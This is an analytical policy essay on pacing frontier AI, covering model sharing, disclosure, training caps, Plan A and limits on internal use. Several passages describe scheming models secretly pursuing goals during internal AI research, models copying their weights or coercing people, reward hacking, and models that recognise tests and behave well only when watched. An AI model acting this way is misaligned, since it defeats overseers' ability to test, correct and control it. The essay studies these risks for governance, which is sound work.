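Supporters of limiting the gap start from the competitive pressure between companies. A company that slows down alone risks losing to one that uses a better research model to improve all its products. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Willison reports that they asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

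Suppose two companies each have $10 billion to spend. Company A spends most of its money on a model that is excellent at AI research. Company B spends most of its money on medical data and on training a medical model. If A keeps its research model to itself, the model speeds up all of A's work, and A may soon overtake B in medicine. If A has to share the model, B can use what A paid for and still has medical data that A lacks.

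The following year, A has a reason to copy B. Each company would rather let the other build the expensive research model and spend its own money elsewhere. Economists call this free-riding and usually treat it as a problem because everyone invests too little, but this rule is meant to reduce investment. Lower investment would slow the automation of AI research without anyone having to set a maximum pace or decide which capabilities are dangerous.

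The incentive exists, since companies already guard their models from each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff had used the coding tool Claude Code ahead of the GPT-5 launch. But besides giving companies a research advantage, models that write good code bring in a great deal of money from customers, and sharing them with a few competitors would not remove that income. The rule would therefore reduce investment in research automation by less than the example suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

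In the short term, overall progress would probably speed up. Suppose the leader's model makes research 1.5 times as fast, while its two rivals' models make it 1.2 times as fast. Sharing would raise both rivals to 1.5 immediately, but lower investment would only affect later models. The rule would also bring more companies close to the frontier, and a slowdown is harder to negotiate among five companies than between two. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could continue without sharing anything and might gain ground.

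Sharing unreleased models among rival companies is worth considering even if it slows nothing down. No single company could easily get far ahead, and safety teams at other companies could find problems that a model's own developer had missed. But sharing would not close the gap between internal and public models, because the public could stay far behind while a handful of companies all used the same hidden models.

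### Weakened and overpriced access

A company could technically obey a sharing rule while giving its rivals a worse model. Fable 5 shows how hard this could be to detect. According to the system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic at first planned to make the model less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so nearly all customers would have noticed nothing. But AI developers, the people a sharing rule is meant to help, would have received worse answers.

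Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within days of the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to the older Opus 4.8. Users can see the switch, but they still get a weaker model for these requests.

People learned about the hidden measure because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. A company that wanted to cheat on a sharing rule would not disclose such a measure. Rivals could test the version they received, but they could not compare it with the internal one. An inspector would need to send the same difficult research tasks to both versions without the company knowing which requests were tests.

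A company could also limit access by charging its rivals so much that they rarely used the model, or by allowing them only a few requests an hour. A high price can be legitimate, because the chips that serve a rival could run the company's own experiments instead. The rule could require companies to charge only what the service costs them, but then someone would have to put a value on those chips. *Model access for third-parties* adds that insiders may be able to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job), while outsiders have to use it as it is.

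*Model access for third-parties* favours giving access to external safety researchers and auditors instead of rival companies, because they pose less of a competitive threat and philanthropists could pay for their use. But their access is uneven. According to comments under the article, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 without safeguards to test before release, while Apollo Research could use Fable 5 only with its strict limits on AI research. Permission to test a model also doesn't necessarily include permission to work with it, so METR might learn what GPT-5.6 can do and still have to write its own software with a weaker model.

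### Jeremy Howard's demand

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, would apply the restriction only to the leading company. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Days later it released Fable 5 with limits on other people's AI research, while its own staff could still use their best model for that work.

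Howard answered, in a thread that Willison reproduces, that the company with the top-ranked model must agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote, adding that it would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible. The demand tests whether companies that call for a slowdown while holding the best model would slow down themselves.

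The frontier could still advance under this rule. The leader could carry on with older models and human researchers, or a rival might use the top model to build a better one, and the ban would then move to that rival. But the rule would stop the leader from using its best model to extend its own lead, which is the feedback in the calculation above.

Anthropic had partly answered the demand in advance. In its essay, it argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, because it would only change who was in front. Anthropic expects that it would slow down if other developers near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. This position is consistent with continuing to use its best model while no agreement exists. But it doesn't answer Howard's complaint about power, because Anthropic's safeguard restricted outsiders but not its own researchers. Anthropic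 restricted outsiders to avoid helping foreign adversaries improve their AI or speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

### Disclosure

A company can also disclose the gap without closing it. Charnock and colleagues list information that developers should disclose about the models they use for AI research and other sensitive work. Some items concern capability, such as scores on tests of AI research and the share of internal computing that these models use. Others cover how long the models work without human direction, how the company monitors them, which uses it forbids and who has access.

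Companies may resist such a long list, so the paper picks out four items as most important for the least trouble:

- the worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how the review works

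A gap limit would depend on the comparison of capabilities, but the paper proposes this comparison only in broad terms, such as whether the internal model is a big step ahead in hacking. That would alert a regulator to a large gap without showing whether it exceeded a precise cap.

The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Reports issued only with new products would miss models that never become products. The earlier reports matter if progress speeds up. In the calculation above, internal capability rises by about 1 unit in the last three months of the third year, as much as public models gain in a whole year.

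Publishing this information could also make companies race harder. If one company revealed that it had moved many of its chips to internal research, its rivals might move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts and publish only summaries. This would protect trade secrets and probably reduce the pressure to race, but it would give the public less of the information that supporters of a small gap want it to have.

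Kokotajlo goes further and proposes that, once models reach a certain level, companies publish their best internal test results and a regularly updated explanation of why they think the public is safe. Their employees could criticise that explanation in public without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. *AI 2040*, a later plan from the AI Futures Project, would also make companies publish every improvement in their algorithms, as part of an international agreement on training.

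All of this depends on companies telling the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate what its internal models can do if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, partly because some reporting is already compulsory and false statements would leave a written record. That seems optimistic for a company whose hidden model is its main advantage over competitors. Independent inspection would help, and it has a precedent. For a report that METR published in May 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they were using internally.

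## The case for limiting training runs

A cap on training applies before a model exists. A company that isn't allowed to train a model can't sell it, use it for research, share it with partners or have its weights stolen. The same rule therefore binds internal and public models, and a regulator doesn't have to decide which deployments count as internal and which as public.

Under a training cap, a company's best internal model and its best public one both come from permitted runs. The company can still be ahead of the public, because it may use a new model for months before releasing it and may then release it with safeguards that make it weaker. But it can't build a model three steps ahead of its public one, which a limit on releases alone would allow.

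The cap would prevent a company from training a larger model even for beneficial purposes, such as finding software flaws or doing safety research. It also wouldn't restrict the use of existing models. If the US government had frozen training in July 2026, Anthropic could have kept using Mythos 5 to look for better algorithms.

Supporters disagree about whether a ceiling on training compute should rise over time. OpenAI suggested in 2023 limiting the growth of training compute, which would let the ceiling rise. The journalist Garrison Lovely wants a fixed ceiling. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), Lovely argued in TIME that the US should ban training runs larger than those behind the AI models that had recently escaped. Lovely also wants companies to disclose the models they deploy internally. Disclosure would still matter under a fixed ceiling, because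 today's strongest models would remain in use.

### Rolling thresholds

A rising ceiling needs a timetable. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would put every frontier company on the same one:

1. Companies register their plans with a regulator, describing how they expect the new model to behave and what would make them stop the run.
2. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies may begin.
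3. All models that companies submit by 30 June enter the same round of evaluation. Later ones wait their turn.
4. The regulator tests the models for up to six months, perhaps with some secret tests. Rival companies may get limited access so that they can try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour.
5. On 31 December the models that pass can go on sale. Safety researchers study them over the following year, while companies train the next size.

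If no model passes, the limit doesn't rise again until one does. A generation in which every model fails would therefore delay all companies, which gives each of them some reason to care whether its rivals' models are safe.

The author argues that this timetable removes the incentive to race, since a company that finishes in February can't sell its model any sooner than one that finishes in June. That is true of sales, but the proposal doesn't restrict internal use before approval. The company that finished in February could use the model for its AI research for ten months before any customer had access. Its lead would be limited to one size increment, because it couldn't start the next run until January. Removing the incentive altogether would require a rule about internal use.

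Enforcement has a similar weakness. The proposal relies mainly on market access, because a company that broke the rules couldn't sell its model in the United States, and few companies would pay for a frontier run without that market. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the proposal that a company with a sudden algorithmic advance might not plan to submit its model. It could use the model internally and profit from its output.

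The proposal also lets anyone train at a given size without oversight two or three generations after the regulator first permits that size. This would let the regulator concentrate on the largest models. The research organisation Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and a regulator with a threshold fixed at that level would have to watch all of them.

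### Starting at the same time

If the ceiling rises once a year, most companies will start their largest runs in early January. The author accepts this as a natural result of the plan. A dangerous ability that first emerges at the new size could then appear at several companies within weeks, before anyone has had time to learn from one case. The regulator would also receive most of its work at once, although the author hopes that its staff could spend part of the year writing new tests and the rest applying them.

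Another reader suggested raising the ceiling smoothly, or in small steps every week or month. Every company would still have the same fixed period for training and evaluation, so none would gain by finishing early. A ceiling that triples each year would rise by about 9.6 per cent a month, or 2.1 per cent a week.

The author saw some merit in limiting training runs. An evaluation that testers developed on one model would be more likely to work on another that was only slightly larger. But companies would hurry to launch each model before a slightly larger one made it outdated, and the regulator would lose the chance to compare models side by side.

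Raising the ceiling in small steps also helps safety researchers less than it appears to. Suppose a model takes twelve months from the start of training to approval, and the ceiling triples in that time. When researchers get the model, companies may already be training others three times as large, just as they would under the annual timetable. Small steps spread out the dates when training starts, but they don't narrow the gap between the models in training and the ones people have studied. To do that, the regulator would need to raise the ceiling more slowly or approve models faster.

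### AI 2040: Plan A

Rolling thresholds could begin in one country. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could pace training together. Its six authors call this scenario Plan A, and they recommend it rather than predict it. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Companies would otherwise build it in 2030.

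*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal that starts with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stopping new training runs. Data centres may still do inference, which means running models that are already trained, so customers keep their chatbots and coding tools. Work on AI safety also continues.

To enforce the freeze, inspectors need equipment that can show whether chips are running a model or training one. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, lists kits for converting existing data centres among the unfinished work in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Even with perfect kits, a company could spend the freeze running its best model on algorithm research, then train a much better one as soon as the freeze ended. The plan also includes monitoring inference, which would make it harder to use the strongest legal models for secret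 AI research.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in more detail how the two governments could monitor data centres. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* puts the share of all the chips that the governments could locate at an estimated 98.5 per cent. The chips would move to licensed sites, where each side's auditors could check what the other was doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

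After long negotiations, training resumes in the early 2030s under a moving ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies still train and sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. This is a full increment limit because it caps the size of each step and sets the pace of the steps, and it applies to the models companies build as well as those they release.

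In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the best human experts. They then use very large numbers of these models, inside guarded data centres, to work on building superintelligence safely. Even this period is fast by ordinary standards. The summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) mentions growth in national output of about 85 per cent by 2032–33. Countries hold growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting holders trade their allowances.

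### Why Plan A makes research public

Under Plan A, frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. It lets each country see the other's research, and a country has to know about a line of work before it can object to it and perhaps agree with the other to ban it.

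Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that publication could help outsiders do better safety research and notice dangerous practices, and could let the public find out what values a company was putting into its models. Companies and countries that were behind could catch up. Publication might also slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors will get for free.

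The last of these effects is doubtful. AI researchers published many of the field's most important discoveries, and progress was fast. A critic of the plan argued that publication had driven that progress and that governments should restrict publication, much as the United States restricts knowledge about nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the critic warned, someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, where no inspector would find it. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

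Once training resumes under the plan, the countries try to get most of their progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Inspectors can count the chips used for larger runs, but a better algorithm is information that would soon reach any secret project. Where algorithmic work is unavoidable, the plan would steer it towards methods that are hard to copy or that only help at large scale. The countries would also keep model weights private, because a secret project could use published weights to speed up its own research.

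If the deal collapsed, companies could use the added chips to resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, according to Kokotajlo. The plan therefore places each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, such as China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Rolling thresholds address the same problem more simply by raising the ceiling often enough that companies have less unused computing power to exploit, but this works only if the ceiling keeps rising.

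The team behind Plan A doesn't think it is likely, putting the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a company's column on the plan, gives 3 to 15 per cent. By the interview in late July, Kokotajlo thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, slowing the Americans would slow them too. If that is correct, a national increment limit on training is worth more than people who fear losing to China usually suppose.

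### A full halt

The simplest training limit is a ceiling that doesn't rise. *AI 2040* includes a full halt as an alternative called Plan S, for shutdown, and expresses some sympathy for it. Under a halt, nobody would have to decide each year how much stronger the next models could safely be, or control an enormous population of expert-level AIs. In the discussion under blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one critic argues that people would lose control of such a population no matter how much regulation and transparency they had.

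The authors mainly object that a halt would eventually collapse. Alexander cites arms control as the precedent. START and its successor, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. After a collapse, the race would start again, possibly with worse relations between the countries. During the halt, secret projects would be working with whatever chips the inspectors had missed. The authors estimate that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so they want to finish the dangerous part of the transition within about that time.

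Both problems also affect Plan A. In the same discussion, a defender of the plan gave the team's estimates: about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040, and about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts by then without being detected. With odds like these, the case for Plan A over a halt depends on getting something valuable from the stronger models before the deal fails. The team admits this, saying that people should prefer a halt if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that stronger models would help much with safety early on.

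The two proposals can be similar in practice. The preferred version of Plan S would stop AI from getting more capable, give the world several years to think, and then resume development by a safer route. This amounts to an increment limit with a very long first waiting period.

Other supporters of a halt would make it harder to reverse. One reader suggested destroying many of the chips, factories and machines used to make advanced chips. Plan A's proponents replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then give its owner a much larger advantage, because hardly anyone else would have any. Better algorithms would make that stock more useful every year.

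### How algorithms weaken the cap

Algorithms are the main problem for any cap on the size of training runs, because the cap limits computing power but not efficiency. If the largest permitted run doubles each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute still grows 6-fold. Now suppose AI research automation packs three years of algorithmic progress into one. The ceiling still only doubles, but efficiency grows by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 times:

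growth in effective compute = 2 × 27 = 54-fold in one year

A government that had planned for 6-fold growth a year would get more than two years' worth in one year. To keep to its plan, it would have to cut the largest permitted training run by 78 per cent instead of doubling it.

The 3 is close to a commonly cited figure. An AI-assisted assessment from 2026 on the AI Prophecy Index, a website that checks predictions against later evidence, reports second-hand an Epoch AI estimate of about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. The ten-year estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, illustrates effective compute with software that becomes ten times as efficient in five years, or about 1.6-fold a year.

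| Efficiency gain in an ordinary year | Effective compute, ordinary year | Effective compute, three years of research in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 8-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 5-fold | 31-fold |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 54-fold |
| 3.2-fold | 6.4-fold | 66-fold |

The estimates differ by a factor of two in an ordinary year and by a factor of eight in a compressed one. A regulator who sets the ceiling in advance would therefore make the largest errors when AI research was speeding up.

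The cap still has some effect. The AI Prophecy Index also estimates that the cost of training frontier models doubles every five to eight months. If computing power grows about as fast as cost, a ceiling that doubles once a year would slow that growth considerably. In the compressed year, a company with the same 27-fold algorithmic gain and no ceiling could increase effective compute by 76-fold or more. The ceiling would limit the increase to 54-fold, which is still large.

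Fast algorithmic progress would be a particular problem for rolling thresholds, because they exempt old run sizes from oversight. Suppose the ceiling has risen from 1 to 2 and then to 4, and runs of size 1 no longer need approval. If algorithms become 27 times as efficient over the next year, a run of size 1 will have nearly seven times the effective compute of the largest run at the start of that year. Companies could then train a new frontier model without approval.

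The proposal acknowledges that it doesn't regulate algorithmic progress directly. It relies on a regulator to measure total computing power and run tests fixed in advance, but not to recognise an important new algorithm. Algorithms also have no natural unit of size. Plan A would make the regulator's job easier here, because experts could measure the efficiency of published methods, whereas a company with secret methods has a strong incentive to understate their efficiency.

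### Reinforcement learning, tools and inference

A rule that counted only pretraining would let a company stop at the limit and then improve the model with as much reinforcement learning as it liked. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that existing rules rely on pretraining as the bottleneck that governments can monitor and control. The paper cited growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be hitting a wall. Kokotajlo notes that predictions of such walls have a terrible record, but the warning applies even without a wall, because companies have another good way to improve their models.

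Some gains don't involve training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these "non-model gains". One source is inference, when a model can reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. The small model Qwen3-4B matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

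Tools and other software around a model can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Restricted data can help too. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A company or government could combine such data with a model that complied with a training cap.

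The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argued that the consequences depend on whether the extra inference is used in deployment or in training. If customers use it, capability depends more on what they can pay for each task, and thresholds based on training compute become much less useful. If a developer uses it during training, a model can spend a long time producing good answers that the next model is trained to produce quickly. Repeating this could become a form of recursive self-improvement, even if each training run is modest.

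A developer can also use more inference than the public can. Customers pay for every token, while a developer can devote a large part of its own chips to one research problem. Two organisations with the same model could therefore get very different results from it, and a cap on training would not prevent this.

A good reply to part of this objection is that non-model gains often depend on the quality of the model. Goemans and colleagues report that more inference did little for earlier models, and that complicated systems of agents can bring larger returns when the underlying model is better. By holding back the base model, a training cap would therefore also limit some of the gains from tools and inference. The paper itself recommends adding other forms of regulation to rules about models rather than replacing those rules. But there is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect, and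 a company that can't train a larger model has more reason to seek other improvements.

### Counting all training

The easiest fix is to count all the training that goes into a model. California's frontier AI law already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so lawmakers at least consider this approach workable.

The limit would have to count the computing used throughout a model's history. Otherwise a company could divide one large run into several permitted ones, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The count would also have to include the computing that older models used to write training data or to solve problems for the new model to imitate, or Ord's cycle would escape the limit. This makes the calculation harder, because if employees generated a thousand answers in ordinary use and the company later trained on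 them, someone would have to decide whether to count the computing that produced them.

Models that learn continually would be even harder to limit. Today's models mostly stay the same between training runs, but Goemans and colleagues discuss systems whose weights would change as they worked. Such a model might improve every day without a training run that had a clear beginning or end. A regulator could limit the total computation a company uses for training each month, but this would limit the company's activity as much as any particular model.

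Even a perfect count would leave the efficiency of algorithms alone. The 54-fold example already assumes that the company obeys the ceiling on training.

### Capping research compute

A government could slow the discovery of better algorithms by limiting the chips that companies use to find them. Kokotajlo's policy suggestions include a rule that 80 per cent of a company's computing power must serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. The limit would cover small experiments as well as frontier runs. It could also cover a thousand copies of an internal model working on better training methods, which a cap on the size of training runs would miss.

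How well this works depends on what research needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple equation:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the algorithms, and E is the computing power used to research them. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra computing power helps. If β = 1 and E stays constant, for example, algorithms improve by the same amount each year. If they start at 1 and reach 3 after one year, they reach 5 after two and 7 after three, compared with 27 if they had kept tripling. If the largest run still doubled each year, effective compute would grow 56-fold over the three years instead of 216-fold.

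The equation's most important assumption is that experiments limit progress and the number of researchers doesn't. If so, adding a million AI researchers without more chips for experiments would not speed up progress, and automating research alone could not compress three years of progress into one. The paper calls the assumption plausible and, in an appendix, considers adding human researchers. If AI researchers can learn much more from each experiment, or make progress through theory and small tests, the cap would slow them less than the example suggests.

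A fixed share also lets a company use more chips for research as its total grows. A company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for research, but with 400,000 it could use 80,000. The rule would also need an absolute limit, or a limit on the total supply of chips. One person who worked on publishing *AI 2040* prefers limiting the supply. Governments would restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve at the resulting slower rate, which this person thinks might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

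A rule on how a company uses its chips would keep it from responding to a limit on large training runs by moving all its chips to algorithm research. But checking how chips are used is harder than counting them. Serving customers and doing research can look alike, particularly when the customer is another AI developer or the company's own subsidiary.

### Capping measured capability

A government could limit AI capability instead of the inputs used to produce it. The limit would then apply whether a company had used more chips, a better algorithm or an unusual set of tools. Plan A sets its moving ceiling on capability for this reason, and Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a version that a company could adopt alone. The company would work out how fast it could safely advance its overall AI capabilities under its current procedures,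 and promise not to go faster.

Forethought, a research organisation, would let a company exceed the limit if obeying it would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception makes a promise to obey the limit easier to accept but also easier to escape, since companies near the frontier tend to believe they are more careful than their rivals. A legal limit on all companies would remove some of the need for the exception.

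Measurement is the harder problem, because the same model can score very differently with other tools or more compute for inference. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking what a model can do at most to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. An increment limit could use the same standard. Tests of internal models would then have to account for the developer's own resources, including its best tools, its private data and perhaps tens of thousands of chips.

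The regulator could require measurements at intervals during a run and stop the run when the model reached the limit. A jump between two measurements could still leave the company with a model above the limit. The government would then have to order the company to delete the model or decide what employees could do with it.

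## The case for limiting internal use

People who want to limit internal use would rather restrict what employees do with a strong model than forbid the company to build it. They argue that a model can cause serious harm before any customer sees it, and that its most dangerous use is AI research.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

In its January 2025 essay, METR compared pre-release tests of AI models with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers, so METR would treat it more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone uses the result.

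Thieves could steal a model's weights and use the model to do harm. An employee could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. A misaligned model could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

A limit on internal use would do little about the risk of theft, which, as METR points out, lasts as long as the weights exist, even if nobody runs the model. That risk is therefore a reason to improve security or not to train the model at all. The limit could do more about misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model, because it can reduce how many people can use the model and how many systems the model can access.

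*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes two ways internal use could end in disaster. In one, a company unknowingly assigns AI research to a scheming model, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. The model might replace the company's safety researchers. Its job gives it access and resources, which it uses without anyone noticing.

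In the other scenario, the company automates its research, its models improve very quickly in private, and it gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders know what has happened. This could happen even if every model did exactly what the company wanted, so tests of the models' behaviour wouldn't prevent it.

Both scenarios involve AI research, which Stix and colleagues expect companies to automate early because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal models.

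It recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use and set rules for which employees may use a model and under what conditions. An internal board and a separate team would oversee these decisions. Companies would also share information about their internal models with cleared staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. None of these recommendations limits how much or how quickly capabilities may increase from one model to the next, so a company could follow all of them and still use a model far stronger than its last one.

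### A gate before wide internal use

A gate is a check that a model has to pass before staff may use it widely. METR wanted companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI went further by requiring a check of Astra's alignment. Lehane adds that the company monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, but he doesn't say what result Astra needed or who could overrule the check.

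OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, also covers AI agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model that reaches the same level in AI research, the only specific requirement is stronger security. This is an odd order of priorities if AI research is the most dangerous internal use.

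Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, as its *Risk Report* (2026) describes. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This weakness affects any such review, since a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched could pass.

Testing is also hard to separate from deployment. To find out how good a model is at AI research, someone has to give it AI research to do. Forethought, for example, suggests that a company that has paused development could give a few employees access to a model and measure how much more they get done. If those employees improve the training software and the company keeps the improvements, the test is also a deployment.

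A regulator could limit the number of employees, the computing power and the length of each trial, and require the company to discard the model's output. Companies would dislike discarding useful work, and researchers would still remember any good ideas from it. A simpler way to protect against misbehaviour is to apply the same safeguards to tests and to real work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something close to this. Since August 2026 the company has required monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, whatever the purpose. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers. Using the same safeguards makes the boundary between tests and real work less important for safety, but a rule that limits research use would still need one.

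A gate mainly controls when staff may use a model. If a company trains a model three steps ahead of its last one and it passes the test, wide use can begin the next day. A larger jump may make the test harder to pass, because the company has less experience with similar models, but that depends on how strict the test is. METR also recommended that companies forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, which is closer to a cap. To make a gate into an increment limit, a regulator would have to reject models that were too far above the last permitted one, however well they did on the test.

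### Keeping new models out of AI research

A narrower rule would let staff use a new model for most work but delay its use in AI research. Anthropic adopted a voluntary version on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

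The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Reuters that Amodei proposes legislation with a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which limits training rather than use.

To estimate roughly how these waits would affect research, suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. Each new model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, while the previous model makes it 1.6 times as fast. During the wait, researchers have to use the previous model.

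| Wait | Average research speed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | none |
| 14 days | 1.94 | 3% |
| 60 days | 1.73 | 13% |
| 90 days | 1.60 | 20% |

With a 90-day wait, researchers are always one model behind. The wait has more effect when a new model is a bigger improvement. In an invented example where the new model makes research five times as fast and its predecessor only doubled the speed, a 14-day wait would reduce research output by about 9 per cent and a 90-day wait by 60 per cent. A fixed wait also becomes stricter as new models arrive more often. If one arrived every four weeks, 14 days would be half of each cycle. Both properties are useful for slowing recursive self-improvement.

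In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the commitment is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that there would be six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Häggström's objection to the length of the wait is hard to answer, since two weeks barely changes the result in the table. The commitment is more useful as a trial of whether a company can keep a model out of one kind of work.

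The wording lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. The second decision could matter a great deal, because developers may keep improving a model for months. A law would also have to cover the snapshots they save along the way, and work that helps research without looking like research, such as writing the software that prepares training data.

If training of Mythos Preview had ended on 24 February 2026, the day wide internal use began, a 14-day wait would have kept it out of capability research until 10 March. A 90-day wait would have lasted until 25 May, two weeks before the public got Fable 5. Unlike the AI Futures Project's release-first rule, such a wait doesn't limit how long the company can use a model the public doesn't have. It also doesn't limit the size of each step, so an increment limit would still need a separate cap on which models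 may do AI research.

### Safety research

A complete ban on research use would stop a company from using its best model to make AI safer. Anthropic's commitment covers only research meant to improve capabilities, so the company can use a new model for safety research from the first day.

The two kinds of research overlap. Part of OpenAI's alignment work is reducing reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Reducing it makes the model more honest and probably also better at its job, because training then rewards real success. Lehane says OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that advance both deep learning and alignment. If a company is allowed to use such a system for alignment but not for deep learning, an inspector would have to judge each project by its purpose.

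Forethought proposes dividing the computing power instead. A company whose AI was greatly speeding up its research would commit to using more than twice as much inference on alignment as on improving capabilities, not counting inference for customers. It would keep its safety research and have less computing power left for building the next model. But the rule wouldn't cap the total, so a company with twice as many chips could double both kinds of research and still comply. Forethought is less sure about this measure than about any of its others, partly because it also depends on telling alignment work from other work.

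Exempting safety research also brings back the first danger that Stix and colleagues describe, because a scheming model would be particularly well placed if its job were to check other models for scheming. An exemption should probably still require a gate and people who can check the model's results by other means. These safeguards can delay safety research. When OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in the summer of 2026, the new requirements held up many kinds of work, so it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

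### Pausing when research speeds up

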